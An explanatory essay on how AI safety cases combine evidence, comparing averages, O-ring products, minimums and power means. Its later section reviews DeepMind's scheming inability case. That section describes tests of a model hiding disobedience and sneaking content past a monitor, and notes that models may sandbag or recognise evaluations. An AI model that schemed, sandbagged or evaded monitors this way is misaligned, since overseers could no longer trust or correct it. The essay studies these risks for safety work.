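# Weakest-link and O-ring reasoning in AI safety cases

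## Safety cases and the problem of combining many results

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written them for decades. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been adapting the method to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A company that builds such a model must decide whether to continue training it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. For each decision, the company must reach a single yes or no from many separate results: scores on tests of dangerous skills, reports from people who tried to break the safeguards, security reviews, and arguments about what all of these imply.

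A strong result can sometimes make up for a weak one, as a good history mark does for a poor physics mark in a school average. In other cases it can't, as when a parachute has a good canopy but its ripcord sticks. Decisions about AI models involve both kinds of combination, often within one document, and readers can't tell from a list of scores alone which kind applies.

### What a safety case contains

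The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe this as part of a change in regulation, in which the regulator set goals instead of prescribing each measure, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to argue that the plant met those goals. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. The approach suits industries that change faster than written rules can, such as AI.

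A safety case supports one top-level claim. For a frontier model, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) asks the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims about particular outcomes, such as that the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) will not leave the company's servers, or that the model will not develop weapons of mass destruction. Other sub-claims concern the setting, for instance that outside companies with permission to modify the model will keep to the terms of service. The developer then looks for ways each part of the system could cause one of the bad outcomes alone, and then for ways several parts could cause one together. Evidence supports the lowest-level claims. Engineers often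 draw the full argument as a flowchart in a standard notation, and *Safety Cases* suggests that developers may also attach a probability to each box and combine these into one estimate of risk.

A safety case needs an argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize one published AI framework for omitting this argument and placing evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The omission matters because the argument is where a reader would learn whether the claim needs good results from every test or from just one.

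Much of the work on AI safety cases starts from four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues set out. The inability argument is that the model lacks a capability the harm requires. The control argument is that measures such as monitoring prevent the model from causing the harm, even if it could do so without them. The trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. The deference argument is that AI advisors at least as credible as human decision-makers say other AI systems are safe.

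Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these in roughly that order as models grew more powerful. Later work covers more kinds of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for example, includes comparative arguments, in which developers infer that a system is safe because it is no worse than some baseline.

### Evidence about capabilities and safeguards

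Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Many are benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Others are uplift studies, in which researchers give only some participants access to a model, then compare how well the two groups perform a task, such as planning a biological attack. Some evaluators test a version of the model without its trained refusals, so that they do not mistake a refusal for inability.

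Current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed in May 2026. The worst behavior that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Some models also recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended. This complicates combining results more than ordinary measurement error does, because ordinary errors in separate tests may partly cancel out, whereas a model that recognizes tests may distort many of the scores in the same direction.

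According to the same agenda, multiple developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyber operations. A developer in that position can no longer base its safety case on the model's inability to cause such harm and has to rely on safeguards instead.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a capable model from doing harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three the company relies on: monitoring, which detects worrying behavior; alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely; and security measures, which limit what a model can reach. The mix changes as a model approaches public release. During research, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI emphasizes sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that contain the model. When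 staff begin to use the model, the company tests its alignment and watches it closely, and on public release it adds protection against misuse at scale.

Individual safeguards sometimes fail. The Singapore agenda cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI products. Developers therefore combine safeguards to limit the damage from any one failure, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defense in depth.

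### Who writes safety cases for AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, which set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024 and has since produced sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues, who trace this spread, think AI safety cases now differ greatly from the original ones. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. AI safety cases have mostly focused on deployment, when the model already exists.

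OpenAI has since argued for safety documentation at an earlier stage, during training. In August 2026 the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. It was concerned about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and about preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines. The company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not claim to have them yet. It also acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power,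 given the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu (卜) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, described the procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority safety alert. The veto is a way of combining judgments in which the least convinced reviewer determines the decision, however confident most of the others are.

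Safety cases have a long history, but it is uncertain whether they make systems safer. Habli and colleagues favor them but acknowledge the critics' point that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and add that industries have adopted them on face validity. They also cite the review that followed the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which highlighted how a safety case can degenerate into paperwork. For AI, they find that the scattered literature does not help with a central question: "how does the whole safety argument come together?"

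### The O-ring

The best-known illustration of one possible answer is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The accident was caused by the failure of an O-ring, a rubber seal, in a joint of one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. The unusually cold morning had stiffened the rubber, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The quality of the shuttle's other parts did not make up for the failed seal. The joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold had stiffened that one too. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name for a model of production in which the quality of each step multiplies that of all the others.

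The story is perhaps too persuasive. Six months earlier, one of Challenger's three main engines had shut down during the climb, and the shuttle still reached orbit. An engine is a much more complex part than a rubber ring, but the effect of each failure depended on how the part fitted into the whole and what could still do its job after it failed.

### Two profiles with the same average

Suppose a developer has examined two models on ten dimensions. Each dimension is a property that the developer tests or argues for separately, such as cyber capability or resistance to misuse. Let each score be the probability that nothing goes wrong on that dimension during the period of use. Real test scores are rarely probabilities of this kind. Refusing 99% of harmful requests in a test, for example, does not give a model a 99% chance of a year without harm. The first model scores 0.99 on nine dimensions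 and 0.50 on the tenth (Profile A), and the second scores 0.941 on all ten (Profile B).

To compare the models, the developer needs an aggregation rule, which turns the ten results into one score or decision. An additive score, such as the average, lets strength on one dimension offset weakness on another. An O-ring rule multiplies the scores, so one score near zero brings the product near zero. A weakest-link rule uses only the lowest score.

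| Aggregation rule | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| O-ring product | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Weakest-link rule | 0.50 | 0.941 |

The two models have the same average, but B has a slightly higher product and a much higher minimum. Deciding which model is safer requires knowing how the ten dimensions are arranged, because each rule fits a different arrangement.

If every dimension is a link, meaning a part that must work for the whole to work, then harm follows as soon as any one of them fails. If the failures are independent, the product is the chance of getting through the period without harm. B has the better chance, at 54% against 46%, but neither is high enough to justify release.

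Suppose instead that the ten dimensions are layers, each meant to stop the same harm if the others fail. Harm then requires all ten to fail. If they fail independently, the probability of that is 0.01⁹ × 0.50 for profile A, or about 5 in 10 quintillion, and 0.059¹⁰ for profile B, or about 5 in 10 trillion. A is now safer by a factor of roughly a million, and its one poor layer hardly matters. Figures this small deserve little trust in practice, since a single cause can defeat several layers together, as the cold did with Challenger's two seals, but they show that the same scores can produce the opposite ranking.

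The average is the right measure when the dimensions represent ten separate harms of equal size and what matters is the total. The expected number of failures is then 0.59 for both models, so a developer has no reason to prefer either. If the harms differ in size, which model is better depends on which harm has the 0.50 probability of failure.

The minimum is the number to look at when an attacker knows where a model is weak and needs only one way in. Such an attacker will ignore A's nine strong dimensions and target the tenth, with a 50% chance of success. The same attacker's best attempt against B succeeds about 6% of the time.

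Suppose the weak dimension in profile A is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. If the model has no knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, a jailbreak won't help them build one, and the 0.50 is tolerable for that harm. If the model does have that knowledge, and no other safeguard stands between it and the user, the nine scores of 0.99 don't prevent the harm, just as Challenger's sound parts didn't save the shuttle. Because the score is 0.50 in both cases, a developer, or a regulator reading the developer's safety case, needs more than the scores to determine when one failed dimension is decisive.

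## The mathematics of averages, products and minimums

The O-ring product comes from development economics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used it to explain why workers in rich countries produce so much more than workers in poor ones, a gap that differences in machinery or skill seemed too small to account for. Kremer argued that many products require a series of tasks, and a mistake in any one can ruin the work done on the others, so small differences in skill multiply into large differences in output. The same algebra applies outside economics to any system whose parts must all work.

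### Kremer's production function

Suppose a firm's product takes n tasks, each with one worker. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, once the worker has done the task. Expected output is then

E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here k is the firm's capital, such as machines and buildings, and α sets how much extra capital adds to output. B is the output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone works perfectly. If capital and the number of tasks stay fixed, expected output is proportional to the product of the qualities, shown in brackets.

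A quality of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and makes the product worthless the other 5%. It can also describe a worker who always leaves a small flaw that takes 5% off the price. Kremer treats the two workers as equal because the firms in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. A reviewer of a safety case can't treat the two as equal, since a 5% chance of catastrophe is much worse than a certain but minor defect.

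The formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, so one worker's error makes another's no more likely. It further assumes that a firm can't substitute quantity for quality, so two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks can't replace one good one. The equivalent assumption in a safety case is that no part has a backup.

### The value of repairing one part

Write P for the product of all the qualities, and hold every quality except one fixed. P then rises in a straight line as that one quality improves, and the slope of the line is the product of all the others:

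∂P/∂qᵢ = P/qᵢ

In profile A from the previous section, nine dimensions score 0.99 and one scores 0.50. Raising the weak score by 0.01 adds about 0.009 to the product, because the other nine scores multiply to 0.91. Raising a strong score by the same amount adds about 0.005, because the other nine scores include the 0.50 and multiply to only 0.46. An equal absolute improvement always adds most to the product on the lowest score. The gain is inversely proportional to the score being raised, so here it is about twice as large for the weak dimension (0.99 / 0.50).

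The two-to-one advantage of improving the weak part is smaller than the Challenger story might suggest. Raising any part's reliability by a given percentage raises the product by the same percentage. The weak part is usually the better target because it has more room to improve. Halving its failure rate raises its reliability from 0.50 to 0.75 and the product by 50%, while halving a strong part's failure rate raises its reliability from 0.99 to 0.995 and the product by about 0.5%. The formula also leaves out how much work each repair takes, and an easy repair to a fairly good part may still be the better use of a developer's time.

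The slope also shows that improving a part adds more when the other parts are strong. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.09 to the product if the other nine scores are 0.99, but only 0.013 if they are 0.80. In Kremer's model, the firm that already has one excellent worker will pay the most for another, so firms hire workers of similar skill. Suppose two workers have a quality of 0.9, two have a quality of 0.5, and they work in pairs to make a good that requires two tasks. Pairing workers of equal quality gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90.

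When qualities multiply, weakness in some parts also reduces the benefit of improving the others. Kremer considers an economy in which quality halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, and so does the benefit of improving any other task, so workers in those other tasks have less reason to invest in their skills. A developer with several poor safeguards could face a similar problem. If three parts must all work and each has an independent 0.1 chance of working, making one of them perfect raises the chance of overall success from 0.001 to only 0.01. Someone who judges repairs one at a time might reject all three, even though making all three parts perfect would guarantee success.

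Backups reverse the O-ring result that each worker adds more when the others are better. Kremer gives the example of two pilots, one of whom takes over if the other fails. The better the first pilot, the less the second adds, so it is best to pair the strongest pilots with the weakest.

### Moving effort between parts

Each of Kremer's workers does one task. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, instead give one worker all the tasks, with a fixed amount of time to divide among them, and ask what happens when machines take over some of the work. The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each, and achieves a quality of a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend h/(n − k) hours on each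 of the others. Output rises if

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > (ah/n)ⁿ

A machine can raise output even if it does a task worse than the worker did. If it takes over one task of ten, output rises as long as the machine achieves more than about 39% of the worker's earlier quality, because the worker has 11% more time for each of the nine remaining tasks and those nine improvements multiply. If machines take over nine of the ten tasks, the threshold rises to about 77%. Gans and Goldfarb call the gain from this extra time the focus effect. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Gans, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on diagnosis.

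Gans and Goldfarb derive three results from this model. Automating one task changes the return to automating others, so a firm can't decide whether to automate each task separately. Firms may adopt several machines at once, even if the machines improve smoothly. And workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they still do become more valuable. Common indices of a job's exposure to AI add up the tasks AI could do, so by this account they overstate how many workers AI will displace. Two occupations with the same average exposure may have quite different prospects, depending on which tasks remain.

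For safety work, the focus effect probably matters less than these figures suggest. In the model, quality grows in proportion to time and has no upper limit, but the probability that a safety check works can't exceed 1. A team that automates one check and spends the time saved on checks that already work 99% of the time has little left to gain.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study production in which every step must be completed and AI can carry out several steps in a row, with a person checking only the last step's output (*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*). Adding a step to the chain saves a check but lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If each of five steps independently succeeds 80% of the time, the chain succeeds 33% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 59% of the time, and at 99%, 95% of the time. Improvements in AI may therefore change little until reliability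 crosses a threshold, at which point a firm reorganizes several steps at once. Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on how firms use AI, where the steps that AI carries out are adjacent far more often than chance would produce. A language model supplied the order of the steps in one of their two datasets, but the pattern also appears in the other, where practitioners had documented the order.

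### Where the product and the minimum differ

Weakest-link reasoning takes the minimum of the parts, while O-ring reasoning takes their product, so the same repair can have different effects under each. Under the minimum, improving the weakest part raises the result by the full amount of the improvement until that part catches up with the next weakest. Improving any other part has no effect, just as raising the rest of a dike doesn't help if water comes over its lowest stretch. Under the product, improving any part raises the result.

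The minimum and the product also change differently when strong components are neglected. If the nine strong scores in profile A fell from 0.99 to 0.60, the minimum would stay at 0.50, but the product would fall from 0.46 to 0.005. A developer who tracked only the minimum would miss that the system had become almost certain to fail somewhere.

Each added part with a quality of 0.99 lowers the product by 1%, so a system of 69 such parts has slightly less than an even chance of working, although its minimum is still 0.99. In Kremer's model, firms accept this loss when the extra task makes the finished good valuable enough. At a quality of 0.99, adding a task is worthwhile if it raises the value of perfect output per task by more than about 1%. Firms with highly skilled workers can therefore make aircraft, while those with less skilled workers do better with simpler goods such as textiles. An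 extra component in an AI system needs a similar justification if its failure alone could cause harm.

Splitting a part into smaller ones is different from adding a new part. In Kremer's example, a waiter's job could count as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three smaller tasks, from noting the order to handling the payment, with a quality of about 0.99 each. The product is 0.97 either way, but the minimum rises from 0.97 to 0.99 even though the waiter hasn't improved. Anyone who reports a minimum can therefore raise it by dividing the weakest dimension into smaller ones, so it is important to know who chose the dimensions and why.

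In probability theory, the minimum is also an upper bound, because the chance that all parts work can't be higher than the chance that the weakest one works. The two are equal only if the failures overlap completely, so that a stronger part never fails unless the weakest has failed as well. For profile B, in which every part scores 0.941, complete overlap would give the system a 94% chance of working, compared with 54% if failures are independent. When every part must work, the weakest-link rule is therefore more lenient than the product, although people tend to think of it as the cautious choice.

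### Power means

Averages and minimums are two members of one family. For n positive scores s₁ to sₙ, the power mean with exponent p is

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)

When the exponent p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic average. As p falls, high scores do less to offset low ones. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Setting p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes to minus infinity the result approaches the minimum.

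| Exponent | Name | Profile A | Profile A with its 0.50 cut to 0.01 | Profile B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.941 | 0.892 | 0.941 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.925 | 0.625 | 0.941 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.902 | 0.092 | 0.941 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.941 |

Exponents of 0 and −1 have little effect on profile A, because one mediocre score among ten still has only a tenth of the weight. They make a large difference only when a score is close to zero. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their O-ring product, and taking the root removes the penalty for having many parts. Ten parts with a quality of 0.99 each have a geometric mean of 0.99 but only about a 90% chance of all working.

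*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) used power means to measure how close AI models had come to artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities comparable to a person's. The scores came from a framework by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who rated models in ten cognitive domains, including mathematics, vision and memory, and averaged the results. By that average, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%. Using the geometric mean instead lowered those scores to 0% and 16%, and the harmonic mean lowered both to 0%.

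Fourati rejects the strict minimum as a practical measure because it misses progress outside the weakest domain, and instead averages the power mean over exponents from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%.

The low figures for GPT-5 depend heavily on one domain. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of a full score, and the 16% depends on that choice. A floor of one percent would have given about 40%, and a floor of one trillionth about 4%. Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but a test with a few dozen questions can't distinguish a millionth from a trillionth.

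Fourati also calculates that if GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 30%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%. The geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%, mostly because the floor would no longer apply. When a rule is very sensitive to near-zero scores, those scores need to be accurate, but many tests give the least information near zero.

### Probabilities, grades and benchmark scores

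The main objection to multiplying test results is that multiplication doesn't make sense for most of them. Kremer's q has a natural zero, at which the finished product is worthless, and a natural maximum, at which it keeps its full value. Probabilities also have both. But a benchmark percentage depends on which questions the designers included and how they marked the answers, so a score of 0% may mean that the questions were too hard, and 100% that they were too easy.

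Moving a test's zero point can change which of two models has the higher product of scores. Suppose model X scores 30% on one test and 90% on another, while model Y scores 50% on both. X has the higher product, 0.27 to 0.25. If each question on the first test has four possible answers, a model could get 25% by guessing. The evaluator could equally well rescale that test so that guessing counts as zero, which would change X's score to 7% and Y's to 33%. Y would then have the higher product, 0.17 to 0.06.

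Changing the unit of one test can change how models rank by average score. For instance, marking a test out of 50 instead of 100 halves that test's weight in the average, which can reverse the order of two models. Moving a test's zero point doesn't affect this ranking, because it shifts every model's average by the same amount. A ranking by product stays the same when a unit changes, because every model's product is multiplied by the same factor. Either change can alter a ranking by minimum, because the minimum depends on comparing scores from different tests directly.

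| Rule | If one test's unit changes | If one test's zero point changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Order may change | Order stays the same |
| Product | Order stays the same | Order may change |
| Minimum | Order may change | Order may change |
| Gate on each test | Verdict stays the same | Verdict stays the same |

A gate is a test that must be passed regardless of the results of the others. Neither change affects its result as long as the pass mark moves with the scale, because the result depends only on whether the score is above or below the mark. Choosing the mark is difficult because it requires evidence about what a given score means in practice.

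The objection rules out treating a product of raw benchmark scores as a probability. Letter grades, such as those in published safety scorecards, have the same problem, because an F makes the product zero if it counts as 0 but not if it counts as 1. Fourati supports the integrated measure partly by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 scored 24% on the integrated measure, which is closer than its 58% average to the 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. But percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have given a different match.

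Fourati's appendix also shows how much a score can depend on the way its components are combined. GPT-5 scored about 60% for hearing with the framework's weights for the separate skills, 33% with equal weights, and almost zero with a geometric mean. The results differed this much because GPT-5 was excellent at speech recognition but scored zero on three of the five skills. An overall score depends on such choices at every level below it.

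A developer can still multiply actual probabilities. To get them, the developer has to specify an event, such as a safeguard failing to stop a particular kind of attack during a year of use, and estimate how likely it is. A benchmark score can contribute to that estimate but can't replace it.

### A power-mean trust score

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, October 2026) proposes using a power mean to decide what an AI agent may do. The paper considers groups of AI agents that work together and rely on each other's output. More trust between agents helps them finish tasks, but it also gives a compromised agent more opportunity to cause harm. Nipu and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that remains cooperative and agreeable while its information becomes unreliable. A system that judged agents by their behavior alone would leave that agent's permissions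 in place.

Their system scores each agent in five areas: reliability of information, behavior, adherence to a role, social accountability and institutional governance. (They call these layers, but the areas don't back each other up, so they are closer to links in a chain.) Each score starts from a running record of passed and failed checks, with recent checks counting for more. A low score in one area then reduces the scores of areas that depend on it, so unreliable information can lower the other four scores. A power mean with a negative exponent combines the five results, giving more weight to areas that have recently caused failures.

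Nipu and colleagues prove that the combined score can't be more than a certain multiple of the lowest of the five scores. With equal weights and the exponent of −6 used in their simulation, that multiple is about 1.3. An agent whose worst area scores 0.2 therefore can't get more than about 0.26 overall, however high its other scores are.

The inputs come from passes and failures, so their zero has a clear meaning and the proposal partly avoids the objection about scales. The scores are still not probabilities. In the simulation, a failed check counts three times as much as a passed one, so an agent that passes 90% of the checks in an area settles at a score of 0.75. The simulated agent loses a high-risk permission at a score of 0.55, which corresponds to passing about 79% of the checks.

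Nipu and colleagues tested the system on a simulated agent, not a real language model. The agent was reliable in every area for 80 steps, then began to pass only 30% of the checks on its information, while its behavior stayed good. Across 400 runs, the system withdrew the permission an average of 3.1 steps after the change, which may be too fast. Under their update rule, three steps lower the expected information score only from 0.75 to about 0.7, so the combined score must have been close to the cutoff before the change. An honest agent could therefore lose its permission after a few unlucky checks.

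The power mean is one of two tests in the proposal. To keep a permission, an agent must also meet a separate minimum score in each area that the permission requires. If developers set those minimums well, the minimums provide much of the protection against one very weak area, and the exponent matters less.

### Three reasons to let the worst part decide

A product or a minimum can be appropriate because every part is needed, because an adversary will choose the worst part, or because someone has adopted a rule that grants a veto. All three reasons can apply to the same system, but each requires different evidence.

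A developer can support the claim that every part of a system is needed by tracing what happens when each part fails. If every part is needed, the product is the right rule when failures are independent, and the answer moves toward the minimum as failures overlap more. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* extends this reasoning to whole supply chains, but the reasoning becomes weaker when there are other ways to reach the same result. The economists Andrey and Seth, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, think it fits individual workers well, firms fairly well, and whole economies much less. They give the example of spaceflight. In the 1980s the space shuttle was the only American vehicle that carried people to orbit. There are now several ways to get there, so a weak link in one of them matters less. Similarly, a step that an AI model can't perform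 might not stop someone seeking to cause harm if they can get help with it elsewhere.

An attacker can make the weakest part of a system decisive even if the parts have no mechanical connection. How decisive it is depends on what the attacker knows and how many attempts they can make. Suppose again that each of the ten scores in profiles A and B is the chance of resisting an attack on that dimension. An attacker who makes one attempt on a randomly chosen dimension succeeds 5.9% of the time against either profile, as the average implies. If the attacker knows the weakest dimension and has one attempt, the minimum is the right guide. An attacker who can try all ten, with independent results, succeeds at least once 54% of the time against A and 46% of the time against B, as the product implies.

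A safety case therefore needs to do more than assert that attackers look for the weakest point. If they can try repeatedly, as users of a public model often can, the strong dimensions add to the risk too, and profile B loses most of the advantage its minimum seemed to give it. Repairs also have a limited effect on an attacker who can change targets, because once the weakest dimension is as strong as the next weakest, strengthening that dimension alone gives no more protection against a single well-informed attempt.

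A veto is different because people create it. OpenAI gave senior leaders the power to each stop a training run, and the separate minimum scores in the proposal by Nipu and colleagues work the same way. A veto can be sensible when reviewers have no common scale for comparing, say, a cyber test with a report on a model's honesty, since nobody has to decide how many points on one are worth a point on the other. But a failed gate shows only that a result fell below a mark that someone chose. Whether harm would follow depends on whether the failed part is needed, what else could stop the harm, and who might try to exploit the failure.

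## Capabilities as a chain of required steps

The O-ring product can also work in favor of safety, because one weak step can prevent harm when an attacker needs every step of a plan to work. Inability arguments depend on this. If a model fails at one of the required steps, its skill at the others doesn't bring the harm about.

Suppose an attack requires ten steps, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. An attacker who succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is about 60%. The table shows the overall success rate when nine steps are easy for the attacker and the tenth is hard.

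| Nine steps | Tenth step | Average | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.6% |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.901 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.905 | 32% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 60% |

The average rises by almost the same small amount in the second and third rows. Perfecting the nine easy steps leaves the attack's chance of success at 1%, while raising the tenth step to 0.50 makes the attack 50 times more likely to succeed than at first. A developer who tracks average capability can't tell these two changes apart.

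The jump can happen without any sudden change in the model. In an O-ring product, the chance of success rises linearly with the model's success rate on the tenth step, so a developer who tests that step separately may notice the danger early. The test only gives this warning if the developer knows which step is missing and is right that the attack needs it. An inability argument therefore has two parts, one about what the harm requires and one about what the model can't do.

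### Stealth and situational awareness

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind about scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument in detail.

DeepMind first claims that a misaligned model working inside the company would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, since oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using those facts to achieve something, and seeking out more. DeepMind then claims that the model lacks at least one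 of these abilities, which is enough for the argument to succeed because the model would need both.

DeepMind measured stealth with five tasks and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human participants. In one task, the model had to act against its instructions and then hide that it had done so. In another, it had to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. It did poorly on both. It also failed to show situational awareness reliably in eleven other tests. DeepMind concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

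The reviewers considered how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model performed badly on these tasks, but only weak support for the claims the safety case depends on, which are that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in real use.

One reason was that the tests overlapped. In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. A model might also fail these tests because it used its tools badly or gave up early. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. These are qualitative judgments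 by a small team that had limited contact with DeepMind, but the overlap is easy to check from the test descriptions.

The two halves of the second claim also share a weakness, because a model could fail both the stealth tests and the situational awareness tests by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out.

The reviewers also disputed whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Neither case involved concealment, but both were accidents, so they don't show that a model could deliberately do similar damage without someone noticing its preparations. Knight Capital's loss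 was also well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure is better evidence because it shows that a single change with enormous consequences can pass ordinary checks.

A stronger objection is that the model's surroundings can make up for an ability it lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running doesn't need to if its prompt contains that information. It also doesn't need to gain access by stealth if an employee has already given it too much. DeepMind mainly tested the model by itself, but a working system also includes tools, memory and permissions.

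Inability arguments stop holding as models improve, and here the developer has good reason to improve the relevant capabilities, because situational awareness and the planning and creativity that stealth requires all make a model more useful. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state what behavior would invalidate it. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used its case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a decision.

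### AI help at each stage of a cyberattack

Real attacks usually have more than two steps, and AI may help with some much more than others. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated this help for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each scenario, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product:

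P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × … × P(sₙ given sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the stages of the attack. Murray and colleagues took them from a standard catalog of attackers' tactics and left out any stage whose failure wouldn't stop the attack. When a stage had several possible methods, they distinguished between attackers who need every method to work, those who can try all of them and need only one to work, and those who can try only one.

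Experts then estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty. Nine human experts did this for one scenario. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

The estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in the study's two benchmarks. The simulated experts often said that attackers would become much more capable once AI got past certain narrow bottlenecks. For an attack on large infrastructure, they thought that the AI of the time gave no meaningful help with sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), but that an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark problems probably would.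 This matches the table above, where most of the risk appears once the last difficult step becomes feasible.

The evidence for these bottlenecks is weak, since it comes from a language model's explanations of its own estimates. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The fall in risk in the other two scenarios seems to be partly an artifact of how the language model expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

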